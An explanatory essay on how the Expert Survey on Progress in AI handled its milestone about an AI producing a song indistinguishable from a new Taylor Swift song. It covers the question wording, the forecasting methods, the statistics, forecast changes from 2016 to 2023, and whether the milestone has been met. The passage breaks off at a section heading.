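# The "Taylor Swift Song" Milestone in Expert Surveys of AI Progress

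## The survey and its question about a Taylor Swift song

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various things, and how good or bad the results will be for people. Its most prominent question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also lists much narrower tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a high-school history essay. One milestone is producing a song that listeners cannot distinguish from a new song by a particular artist, and the organizers gave Taylor Swift as an example. This milestone has appeared with the same wording in every published round since 2016, so the answers give a small, fairly clean record of how experts' expectations about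 AI music changed.

### Who runs the survey and who answers it

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs ESPAI, and Katja Grace of that group has led every round. She and her colleague John Salvatier ran the first in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who were then at Yale and Oxford. They wrote to researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted responded.

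*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next two rounds, in 2022 and 2023. For 2022, the organizers wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences the year before (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS) and used the other half of the addresses for a different survey. For 2023, they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose address they could find.

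| Round | Dates | Whom the organizers invited | Respondents | Response rate | Milestones in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| 2022 | June–August | Half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | October | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

The falling response rate is less worrying than it looks. Larger mailings usually have lower response rates, and Grace and colleagues cite an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The organizers also paid participants. In 2016 they sent $250 to every tenth person who completed the survey. In 2023 they offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, saw a much higher response from the paid group, and extended the offer to everyone. Their invitations described the topic only vaguely, so people with strong views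 on AI-generated pop music are unlikely to have been overrepresented.

A more obvious limit is the respondents' expertise. They qualified only by having recently published research on AI. The organizers did not select them for skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, or for knowledge of music, although the Taylor Swift milestone depends on what experienced listeners can hear.

A fourth round has taken place, but its results do not seem to be out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 31, 2025 post about the survey's methods, Grace listed the fourth round as "2024 (results coming soon!)". The post draws on a few write-in comments from that round, so respondents had already answered it. The *FAQ* was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026, and its line about the results had not changed in June. The latest public answers therefore appear to be those from October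 2023.

Baobao Zhang and others followed up the 2016 round with a survey in 2019, but it does not fill the gap before 2022. According to the results page for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's group reworded or altered many of the questions.

### What the question asks

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the original questionnaire, in which the song is number 28 of the 32 tasks. The task is to "produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", for example a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish" from a new one by Taylor Swift.

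The song has to be new, so a cover or a close copy of an existing hit would not count. Swift is an example, and on a literal reading any artist would do. Unlike the definition of high-level machine intelligence, the question does not include the word "unaided", so it does not specify how much a human producer may help. It also does not specify who counts as an experienced listener or how to run the test, and both details matter a good deal in deciding whether AI has passed.

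Respondents got one firm definition, which was of feasibility. The survey is about when a task becomes feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced AI labs "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. The instructions tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

This makes the milestone easier to reach than it may sound. If a large lab could build the system with ten months of work but decides not to, because the singer's lawyers would object or the money is better spent elsewhere, the task still counts as feasible. A convincing imitation would therefore show that the task was feasible by the date it appeared, and perhaps as much as a year earlier, but the lack of one shows little. Cost is also a weak constraint, since a very rich lab only has to be able to afford the song, whereas high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than human workers.

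The questionnaires indicate that respondents saw the definition, so it could have shaped their answers. In 2016 it appeared directly above the tasks, both for people who gave years and for people who gave probabilities. The 2022 questionnaire, which shares its title with the results page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), puts the definition in the same two places. For 2023, the results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), quotes the definition in the same words, as does the journal paper. The 2017 paper's table of milestones gives the task descriptions without the definition, so someone who knows the item only from that table could easily mistake it for a forecast of when such songs will appear.

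The song's description is also identical in the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, and Grace and colleagues state that all 32 task questions stayed the same from 2022 to 2023. The organizers did update some other tasks as the field advanced. In 2016, for instance, one item said that certain Atari games "have posed problems" for a type of neural network, and by 2022 this had become "initially posed problems". The organizers kept every old task in the list whether or not they believed AI could already do it, so the song's presence in 2023 does not show that they thought AI still couldn't write it.

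### How many people answered it

The 32 original tasks cover translation, image recognition, games, robotics, programming, answering questions, mathematics and creative work. The 2023 survey added seven more, including building a payment processing website, fine-tuning a language model and wiring a house. Each researcher saw only four tasks, chosen at random, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the results page for the first round.

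Because of that rule, each milestone had far fewer respondents than the survey as a whole. With 352 respondents answering four tasks each out of 32, an average task would get 44 answers. The Taylor Swift milestone got 41, or about one respondent in nine. The number varied by chance, so only 24 people answered the question about the computer game StarCraft, while 52 answered one about working out the physical laws of a virtual world. In 2023, the much larger sample produced around 250 estimates per task.

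Because the allocation was random, the 41 are a fair sample of the people who responded, but a few unusual answers can shift the average of so small a group. There is also little evidence of how they understood the question. Grace writes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the organizers tested questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey. In the 2016 survey itself, only a random fraction of respondents saw a box for comments on how they interpreted the tasks.

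### The Top 40 milestone

The item just before the Taylor Swift one in the list is also about music. It calls for a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", roughly the forty biggest hits in the country at the time, and requires the system to deliver the whole song as an audio file. The Taylor Swift item doesn't state this requirement. Most respondents presumably pictured a finished recording with Swift's voice on it, but a strict reader could argue that machine-written music and lyrics recorded by a human soundalike would satisfy the item.

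The Taylor Swift and Top 40 milestones call for different skills. A system trained on all of Swift's recordings might produce a dull ballad that experienced listeners accept as hers. It would meet the Taylor Swift milestone but could still miss the Top 40 one. Another system might write a catchy dance track for a fictional singer, which could chart even though no one would mistake it for Swift's work. The milestones would differ even more if the artist were less popular, since a perfect imitation of an obscure folk singer might never come near a chart.

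It is not obvious whether imitating an artist or producing a hit is harder. An imitator has a fixed target and plenty of examples to learn from, while a hit has to please listeners who do not know in advance what they want. But fans know an artist's voice intimately and can spot a fake from a small flaw, whereas an invented singer has no original to match. The 2016 responses do not settle the question, because the combined forecasts for the two tasks were less than a year apart.

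The two questions are similar enough in subject that people conflate them. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* presents them side by side and draws from them the headline that most machine-learning researchers expect machines to create "top quality music by 2036". But one question is about resemblance and the other is about popular appeal, and neither is about quality. A researcher could be confident about both while doubting that a machine would write anything great.

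### Why the authors thought it mattered

On the 2016 results page, Grace explained why the item interested her. As far as she knew, many of the narrow milestones had never been forecast before, and she thought many had social implications. She gave music as an example, asking whether, if in ten years machines could write hits as well as Swift does, and could also write hits that sound like Swift as well as Swift can, perhaps faster and more cheaply, "will that be the end of the era of superstar musicians?" She acknowledged that this was perhaps less important than human extinction, which the survey also covers, but saw some value in watching big changes other than the most important one.

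Her scenario requires both song milestones, because the machine has to write hits and also sound like Swift. Somebody would also have to release the cheap imitations on Spotify, and an audience would have to prefer them. Under the survey's definition of feasible, respondents disregard whether anyone would release the songs. A forecast for the milestone is at best a forecast of when one precondition for the end of superstar musicians will be met.

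The later paper gives a more commercial reason. Grace and colleagues list songs that pass for real ones "by hit artists such as Taylor Swift" among several "very economically valuable" tasks, along with coding a payment site from scratch, but they don't estimate the value. They also added the words "hit artists", since the survey question refers only to "a particular artist". Their economic point depends on that addition, because an undetectable imitation of a singer with two hundred fans would also count and would earn almost nothing.

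The item's prominence has varied more than its wording. In 2017 Grace and colleagues left it out of their main chart of forecasts, which showed only milestones that a short label could describe accurately. The quality of the answers played no part in the choice. The chart included the Top 40 item, which had 38 respondents, while the Swift item had 41. The Swift item appeared only in the supplementary tables, under a ten-word label. By the 2023 round the organizers had shortened the label to "Fake new song by specific artist" and included the item in the main chart. The abstract of the January 2024 preprint on that round, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gave it as one of three examples of tasks with at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. The abstract of the journal version, published twenty-one months later, keeps the other two examples but drops the song.

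## How the answers become a forecast date

The organizers calculated from the 2016 answers that the Taylor Swift milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible within 10.8 years, or by early 2027. They turned each respondent's three numbers into a curve, averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50%. An equally defensible calculation from the same answers would have given ten years or less.

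### Two ways of asking

The organizers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group got the fixed-probabilities framing, which asks how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other got the fixed-years framing, which asks for the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts lists the median answers for the two song milestones:

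| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10% / 50% / 90% | Fixed years: chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 5 / 10 / 20 | 60% / 75% / 99% |
| Top 40 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 27.5% / 50% / 90% |

The AI Impacts headline about top quality music "by 2036", 20 years after the survey, fits the Taylor Swift answers fairly well. But the fixed-years group gave the Top 40 milestone only an even chance by then.

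In principle, the framing should not matter. A respondent's beliefs about when something will happen form a single curve, with probability rising over time, and under each framing the respondent gives three points on it. Someone who answers "ten years" when asked when the chance will reach 50% should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance within ten years.

In practice, people asked about fixed years usually give later forecasts. AI Impacts reports on its 2016 results page that researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The organizers had seen the same tendency when they tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Grace and colleagues report that the difference remained in 2023, when the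 combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 in the fixed-probabilities group.

### Fitting and averaging the curves

Each respondent gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to fill in the years between them. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, determine each curve. When the shape is a whole number, one can picture a task that needs that many breakthroughs in a row, each taking a random time whose average is the scale. With a shape of 1, success is equally likely in every year until it comes, and the curve is an exponential. With a higher shape, early success is unlikely because several breakthroughs have to happen first, and the probability then climbs steeply.

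For each respondent, the authors chose the curve by least squares. If the respondent's answers pair the times t₁, t₂ and t₃ with the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and F(t) is the curve's probability that the task is feasible by time t, the best curve is the one that minimizes

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)².

The researchers then averaged the curves. If 41 people answered, the combined probability for any future date is the mean of their 41 probabilities for that date. The forecast date is when this average reaches 50%. The 2017 paper's table labels this date the "median", which is easy to misread as the middle respondent's answer.

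Averaging respondents' probability curves instead of their 50% dates limits the effect of a single extreme answer. When respondents in 2023 wrote "never" or "infinity", the organizers entered 100 million years, as Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint. One such answer among 40 would push the average date at least 2.5 million years into the future. When the curves are averaged, the same person only contributes a probability of zero.

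### A worked example with the song answers

The method is easier to follow if one pretends that the median answers came from two people. The fixed-probabilities person says 10% by year 5, 50% by year 10 and 90% by year 20. A gamma curve with shape 4 and scale 2.8 years comes close:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/2.8.

It gives 10.6%, 47.9% and 92.5% at those dates, and reaches 50% after 10.3 years.

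The fixed-years person says 60% by year 10, 75% by year 20 and 99% by year 50. An exponential curve with a mean of 12 years, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/12), gives 56.5%, 81.1% and 98.4% for the same years and reaches 50% after 8.3 years. Both this curve and the gamma curve are convenient approximations, not exact least-squares fits. Their average crosses 50% at about 9.6 years, when the gamma curve is at 44.8% and the exponential at 55.1%.

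For the Top 40 milestone, the fixed-probabilities curve is the same. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16 years fits the fixed-years answers well, giving probabilities of 25.9% at 10 years, 52.5% at 20 years and 90.0% at 50 years. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 12.7 years.

The published dates are 10.8 years for Taylor Swift and 11.4 years for the Top 40. The Taylor Swift date is more than a year later than in the example, and the Top 40 date is more than a year earlier. This is probably mainly because the authors averaged everyone's curve, while the example uses only the median answers. Suppose a fifth of respondents gave a convincing Taylor Swift song almost no chance in the next 11 years. The others would have to average about 62.5% for the combined curve to reach 50%. The median answer would stay the same however many decades away those doubters put the date.

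The same effect can work in the other direction. When the median answer is 60%, answers can fall further below it than above it, so the average is likely to be below 60%. When the median is 27.5%, as it was for the Top 40 at ten years, the average is likely to be higher. Averaging therefore tends to bring the forecasts for the two songs closer together, and the published dates are only 0.6 years apart, compared with about three years in the example.

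### How much the differences between the songs mean

The fixed-years framing usually produces a later date, but it did not for the Taylor Swift milestone. The two songs look equally difficult under fixed probabilities but very different in difficulty under fixed years.

The missing framing effect is unusual but not unique. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of exactly ten years for an even chance, so the fixed-years group's ten-year answers can be compared directly with 50%. Those answers were below 50% for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three (the Taylor Swift song, transcribing speech and assembling LEGO sets). Even for the Taylor Swift song, the fixed-years group gave higher probabilities only for the early years. It gave a 75% chance within 20 years, whereas the fixed-probabilities group gave 90%.

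The songs' identical answers under fixed probabilities are weak evidence that respondents found them equally hard. Five, ten and twenty are natural round numbers for a guess, and six quite different tasks ended up with exactly those medians:

| Task | Fixed years: median chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | Published 50% date | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in noise | 65% / 95% / 99% | 7.8 years | 33 |
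| Taylor Swift milestone | 60% / 75% / 99% | 10.8 years | 41 |
| Top 40 milestone | 27.5% / 50% / 90% | 11.4 years | 38 |
| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 50% / 70% / 99% | 11.6 years | 42 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 30% / 70% / 95% | 11.8 years | 28 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% / 40% / 80% | 14.8 years | 52 |

Researchers probably didn't think all six were equally far off. The fixed-years framing seems to have separated them better, although some of that separation must be due to chance.

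With respondents split roughly evenly between the framings, about 20 people answered each song question in each framing. If their probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the median of 20 answers would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The fixed-years group's median was a 60% chance of the Taylor Swift milestone within ten years, only 10 points above 50%, so the apparent lack of a framing effect could easily be noise.

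The difference between the two songs under fixed years is harder to dismiss. At ten years it is 32.5 points, a little over twice the standard error of about 15 for a difference between two such medians. This would be fairly good evidence if someone had predicted the difference in advance, but it is one of many possible comparisons among 32 tasks, and it stands out because it is large.

The two song questions also went to mostly different people. Each person got four random tasks, so only about four of the 41 people who got the Taylor Swift question would also have seen the Top 40 one. Part of the gap may therefore come from one group being more optimistic about AI in general.

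The 0.6-year difference between the published dates means even less. If respondents' probabilities near the forecast date had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 41 of them would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. The combined curve in the worked example rises by about 5 points a year near that date, so sampling error alone would make the date uncertain by about a year in either direction. The 2017 paper gives no margin of error for individual milestones.

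### Why the authors average the two framings

Earlier forecasting research had found similar differences between the framings, but Grace and colleagues thought it didn't clearly show which was more accurate, so they averaged the two. They gave the same reason for weighting them equally in 2023. Averaging is a reasonable default, because picking one framing without evidence would risk picking the worse one and would let authors choose whichever date they preferred.

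The average can still be wrong, and it hides how much the answer depends on how the question is asked. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues treat framing effects as evidence that even the combined forecasts are not accurate guides.

Katja Grace answered several criticisms of the method in the AI Impacts *FAQ* of October 2025, which mainly discusses the 2023 round. Because few people answered certain questions, some critics inferred that many had skipped them. Grace explains that questions were randomly assigned, so not everyone saw each one, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Skipping therefore explains little of the shortfall, but the groups answering each question are still small.

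Another objection is that AI researchers have no sound technical basis for such forecasts. Grace answers that policy has to rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. I think this is a good reason to run the survey, but not to read much into the decimal place in 10.8. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and lists their inconsistency across framings first among the survey's weaknesses.

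### What the December 2024 reanalysis changed

AI Impacts has also published a more technical critique of its own calculations, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the 2023 data with new code. Its charts cover high-level machine intelligence, the automation of all jobs and several individual occupations, so the paper gives no revised date for the song. Its criticisms still apply to the song's date, because the organizers calculated it in the same way.

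The gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gives three points, so the curve usually misses at least one of them. Adamczewski found that least squares made this worse. This method gives an error of 5 percentage points the same weight near 50% as near 99%, although moving from 94% to 99% changes the odds much more than moving from 50% to 55%. In the worst cases, the fitted curve matched only two of the three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

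Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve is therefore unlikely to have distorted the song's forecast date much, although errors are less likely to cancel out among 41 people than in the larger 2023 groups.

How to combine the curves matters more. The organizers take the mean of everyone's probabilities at each date, while Adamczewski takes the median. In the 2023 data, the median curve started below the mean and later rose above it, so the median gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement and considered the mean reasonable.

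Adamczewski's method, which uses the median, would put the Taylor Swift milestone at ten years or sooner. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group expected an even chance within ten years, and at least half of the fixed-years group gave a chance of 60% or more by then, so at least half of all respondents were at 50% or higher after ten years. The same reasoning puts the Top 40 date somewhere between 10 and 20 years. With the same answers, using the median could therefore put the two song dates much further apart than the published 0.6 years.

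Adamczewski also wanted charts to show how much respondents disagree. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the combined curve to show uncertainty in the average, but casual readers could mistake the band for the range of opinion. The new charts shade the middle half of individual forecasts, because a band covering 95% of them would fill almost the entire plot.

AI Impacts welcomed these changes as improvements in a short post announcing the work, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and pointed readers to the open-source code. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts plans to use that code for future rounds. If it also adopts the median, it will have to recalculate the older dates the same way before comparing them with new ones.

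## How the forecast moved from 2016 to 2023

The expected date of the Taylor Swift milestone hardly changed over the three published rounds. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected it in 2026 or early 2027, and those surveyed in 2023 gave it at least an even chance by 2028. The expected wait fell from about eleven years to about five, roughly in line with the seven years that had passed.

A steady forecast date could mean that researchers judged the technology well from the start. It could also be a coincidence of round numbers, if respondents said "ten years" in 2016 and different respondents said "five years" in a later survey. The song forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right, but the forecasts for other tasks help.

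### Two series of dates

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay on the first two rounds, uses the median answer to when AI would have an even chance of doing each task. Grace and colleagues use the aggregate forecast, the date when the average of the respondents' curves reaches 50%.

| Survey | Median answer, Taylor Swift | Median answer, Top 40 | Aggregate forecast, Taylor Swift | Aggregate forecast, Top 40 |
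|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2026 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2029 | Later than in 2023 (chart only) | Later than in 2023 (chart only) |
| 2023 | – | – | By 2028 | Chart only |

The charts show the 2022 and 2023 aggregates as dots and don't give exact dates for either song. The phrase "by 2028" comes from the abstract of the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues.

Comparing the 2016 median with the 2023 aggregate would be misleading, because part of the apparent delay would come from the change of method. The same 2016 answers gave 2026 as a median and early 2027 as an aggregate. Alexander's 2016 dates also match the fixed-probabilities answers without the fixed-years group.

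One chart ranks the 32 tasks shared by the 2022 and 2023 surveys by how far their aggregate dates fell. The Taylor Swift song is near the middle, among the 21 tasks that moved earlier. Another chart ranks the 2023 forecasts from soonest to latest, with the Taylor Swift song eleventh of 39 tasks and the Top 40 song twentieth. The two were almost level in 2016, so researchers seem to have come to see writing a hit as the harder task.

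### The change between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues tested whether the answers for each task had changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They used only the fixed-probabilities group's answers for a 50% chance. For the song, these answers probably came from about 125 people in 2023 and fewer than 50 in 2022.

They chose Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. To get a trimmed mean, one sorts the answers, drops a fixed share from each end (often 20%) and averages the rest. This suits the data because a few people answer "never". In 2022 the organizers replaced such answers with the largest number anyone else had given, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. An ordinary average would depend heavily on the replacement value, but a trimmed mean is unaffected by it as long as such answers are rare.

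The results table gives no unit, but the answers behind it are in years after each survey. When someone wrote a calendar year such as 2033, the organizers subtracted the year of the survey. The differences therefore show how much the predicted wait shrank. The rounds were about fourteen months apart, so a forecast of the same calendar date would give a wait about 1.2 years shorter in the second round. The last column below adjusts for this.

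| Task | Fall in the wait, in years | 95% interval | p-value | Implied change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift milestone | 2.38 | −0.45 to 5.22 | 0.096 | 1.2 years earlier |
| Top 40 milestone | 2.64 | −1.24 to 6.52 | 0.165 | 1.5 years earlier |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 | 0.012 | 1.6 years earlier |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.06 | 2.42 to 9.70 | 0.004 | 4.9 years earlier |
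| Win the World Series of Poker | 1.04 | −1.44 to 3.52 | 0.372 | 0.1 years later |

If researchers had expected the same wait in both rounds, a difference at least as large as the song's would occur by chance about one time in ten. This is weak evidence of a change and misses the usual 5% threshold. The forecast may still have changed, since the interval also includes a fall of five years.

The test is even less conclusive about the calendar date. After adjustment for elapsed time, the forecast date for the song moved an estimated 1.2 years earlier, which is less than one standard error from no change. The interval runs from about 1.6 years later to about 4 years earlier.

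The other tasks make a real shift more plausible. The predicted wait fell for 27 of the 32 tasks, and seven of the changes were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce one or two. The tests are not independent, because each person answered several questions, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The song's estimate is consistent with this pattern but adds little evidence for it.

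The wider range of conferences in 2023 probably did not cause the change. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not, and the two groups' forecasts for the song differed by less than a month.

### How the other tasks moved

From 2022 to 2023, the aggregate dates for the 32 shared tasks moved 1.0 year earlier on average. Unlike the test results, this figure is in calendar years. The date for bestselling fiction moved earlier by the most. Most of the language tasks moved earlier, while 11 tasks moved later, including StarCraft, folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and Angry Birds. This is roughly the pattern one would expect, since ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. Oddly, the high-school history essay also moved later.

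Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had forecasts that moved later and three had forecasts that moved earlier. For most of those tasks, then, the recent move towards earlier dates had not made up for the previous delay. They do not name the 18 tasks in that passage, and the 2016 questionnaire had 32, so the song may not be among them.

The aggregate date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. The forecast for the song had no comparable drop, although a date only a few years away has much less room to move earlier.

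For the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked their main sample about 18 of the 2016 milestones and four new ones. They report that respondents expected the Top 40 song sooner than respondents had in 2016, but they give no date for the Taylor Swift song, and it is unclear whether the main sample was asked about it. They also contacted the 2016 respondents again and gave them the same milestones as before. Some of these people should have seen the Taylor Swift question a second time, but that would be only about five people, since the milestone analysis included 41 returning respondents and each had received four random tasks in 2016.

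A forecast from the 2019 survey would not have been directly comparable anyway, because Zhang and colleagues asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas the other rounds asked when it would be feasible. Their version is harder to satisfy because somebody has to build the system and show it. An earlier date from the 2019 survey would therefore suggest greater optimism, but a later one might only reflect the delay between a system becoming feasible and being released.

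Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones, while 15 of the 18 were later in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. These results seem to conflict, but both the wording and the calculation differed. They built a single curve from the median shape and median scale of all respondents' gamma curves. That method gives a mid-2021 date for the 2016 answers about poker, while the plain median gives 2019.

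### Fixed dates and fixed distances

Alexander used the 2016 and 2022 medians to ask how respondents make their forecasts. Some may expect a technology to arrive in a particular year. Unless they learn something surprising, they should name the same year whenever they are asked, so after six years their estimate of the time remaining should be six years shorter. Others may simply pick a number of years that sounds sensible for a task of that difficulty. They would still give the same number six years later, so their predicted date would move back by six years.

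Platt's law is the extreme case of the second habit. It is named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander suggests that forecasters use such a number partly as a signal that the technology is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to ask which current research will get there. Six years might signal something similar for an easier task, whether the forecast was made in 2016 or 2022.

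If the median wait was w₁ years in 2016 and w₂ years in 2022, the date moved by

6 + w₂ − w₁ years.

A result of 0 means the forecast date stayed the same, and 6 means the wait stayed the same. For the Taylor Swift song, the wait fell from ten years to five, so the date moved one year later. An unchanged wait would have put it in 2032. The wait for the Top 40 song fell from ten years to seven, so its date moved three years later, which was also the median shift across all 32 tasks. The average shift was only about one year because three tasks (bestselling fiction, the Putnam mathematics competition and proving publishable theorems) moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

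By this measure, researchers as a whole were halfway between the two habits, but their forecast for the Taylor Swift song was much closer to a fixed date. People remembering their old answers can't explain this, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, according to Alexander.

The one-year move looks less impressive beside the other tasks. Alexander's tables imply these 2022 waits for the 15 tasks that had a ten-year median in 2016:

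| Median wait in 2022 | Tasks that had a ten-year median in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Simple Python code |
| 5 years | Taylor Swift song; transcribing speech; reading text aloud; video from a new angle; all Atari games; LEGO sets; open-ended factual questions; physical laws of a virtual world |
| 6 years | Translating speech with the help of subtitled films |
| 7 years | Top 40 song |
| 9 years | Explaining moves in a game |
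| 10 years | Playing an unfamiliar computer game; 5 km race; questions with no definite answer |

The song had the same median as seven other tasks in both rounds, including LEGO assembly and speech transcription. It seems unlikely that researchers tracked progress in all eight separately and found each exactly five years away. Half of the 32 tasks had a five-year median in 2022. "Five years" seems to have replaced "ten years" as the usual answer for something difficult but not outlandish.

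A respondent in 2022 who still expected the milestone in 2026 would have had to answer "four years", and the nearest popular answer is five. The one-year move to 2027 could therefore come from people who still expected 2026 but rounded up. It could equally come from people who had grown more optimistic about AI in general but had no particular view about music.

The table is evidence that at least some respondents considered the tasks individually. The forecasts for three of the fifteen tasks stayed at ten years, while the forecast for the Python task fell to three years. The forecasts for the two song tasks also diverged, even though respondents could easily have treated them as the same question.

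### Tasks that AI had already done

The poker forecasts raise the most doubt about the song forecast. In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker within three years. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals, and all three judges who graded the milestones for Alexander agreed that this met the milestone. Zhang and colleagues also considered the task done and left it out of their survey. Yet the median respondent in 2022 said it would take another five years, until 2027. The predicted date had moved by eight years, whereas it would have moved by six if respondents had again said three years.

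The Taylor Swift song also had a 2022 median of five years. If that was the typical answer for something AI had done three years earlier, the median alone doesn't show that respondents knew how close AI was to imitating a singer.

As with poker, respondents in 2022 gave a future date, 2025, for both simple Python code and the grouping of unfamiliar images, which Alexander's judges dated to 2021. Atari may be another case. Its 2022 median was 2027, but Zhang and colleagues counted it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system. Alexander's table lists it as unmet.

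A researcher who knew about Pluribus may have found it strange to be asked when AI will be good at poker, and might reasonably have concluded that the organizers meant something harder. Alexander considers this possibility and notes that a few people did answer zero. Many respondents probably assumed that any task on the list was still unsolved.

To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five tasks that the judges thought ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Respondents had no reason to suspect trick questions here, since no system had publicly done these tasks yet, but their median forecasts were still badly wrong, at four, five, five, nine and ten years.

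The comparison with the ChatGPT cases is useful but doesn't fully answer the objection. Failing to foresee an unreleased product is an ordinary forecasting error, but someone who says a finished task is five years away must either not know it is finished or have misread the question. The ChatGPT cases show that respondents could give dates that were far too late without being confused, but confusion may still have played a part in the poker answers. Many respondents may also not have heard of Pluribus, since someone who works on medical imaging has little reason to follow poker. They would have little reason to follow music generation either.

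Alexander also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that respondents in 2022 expected soonest and those that AI then achieved. The grading is debatable in places. For example, one of Alexander's tables dates the task of making a video from a new angle to 2021, while the other lists it as not yet done. But it would take many such errors to hide a strong correlation.

The aggregate forecast date for poker was still moving later in 2023. The fixed-probabilities group's wait fell by 1.04 years, slightly less than the time between the surveys. This is partly due to the method, which uses a gamma curve that gives a probability of zero on the day of the survey. The aggregate forecast for a finished task can therefore come very close to the survey date but can never fall before it.

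## Whether AI has reached the milestone

Whether AI has reached the Taylor Swift milestone depends on how one reads the survey question. By December 2026, listeners had mistaken many AI songs for human work, and some for new releases by a famous singer. But no published experiment appears to have played experienced fans a new AI song and an unfamiliar real song by the same artist and asked them which was which.

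### What the wording leaves open

Anyone who wants to score the milestone has to settle several points that the questionnaire doesn't:

- Who counts as an experienced listener? A fan who knows every album, a record producer who doesn't care for Swift and someone who simply hears a lot of pop might all qualify. The choice matters, because recognizing the norms of a style takes at least a little expertise, as *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out.
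- Is one lucky song enough? The task is to produce "a song", so a system that fails 999 times and then succeeds has arguably done it.
- What has to match? A perfect copy of Swift's voice could sing lyrics that no fan would believe were hers, over a drum track from another decade.
- How much may people help? A songwriter could write the song, a session singer could record it and software could then replace the voice.
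- Do listeners judge blind? Somebody who finds a song on Swift's own streaming page has a strong reason to believe in it before it starts playing.

The task only has to be feasible, so legal limits and companies' refusals to imitate artists don't count against success. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes such refusals at two leading song generators. Suno forbids artist names in its style tags, while Udio replaces them with generic descriptions. For "Taylor Swift", Udio substituted tags including "alt-pop", "synthpop" and "lethargic". A disappointing result from a request that names an artist is therefore better evidence of the company's policy than of the model's limits.

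### Levermore's verdict in 2023

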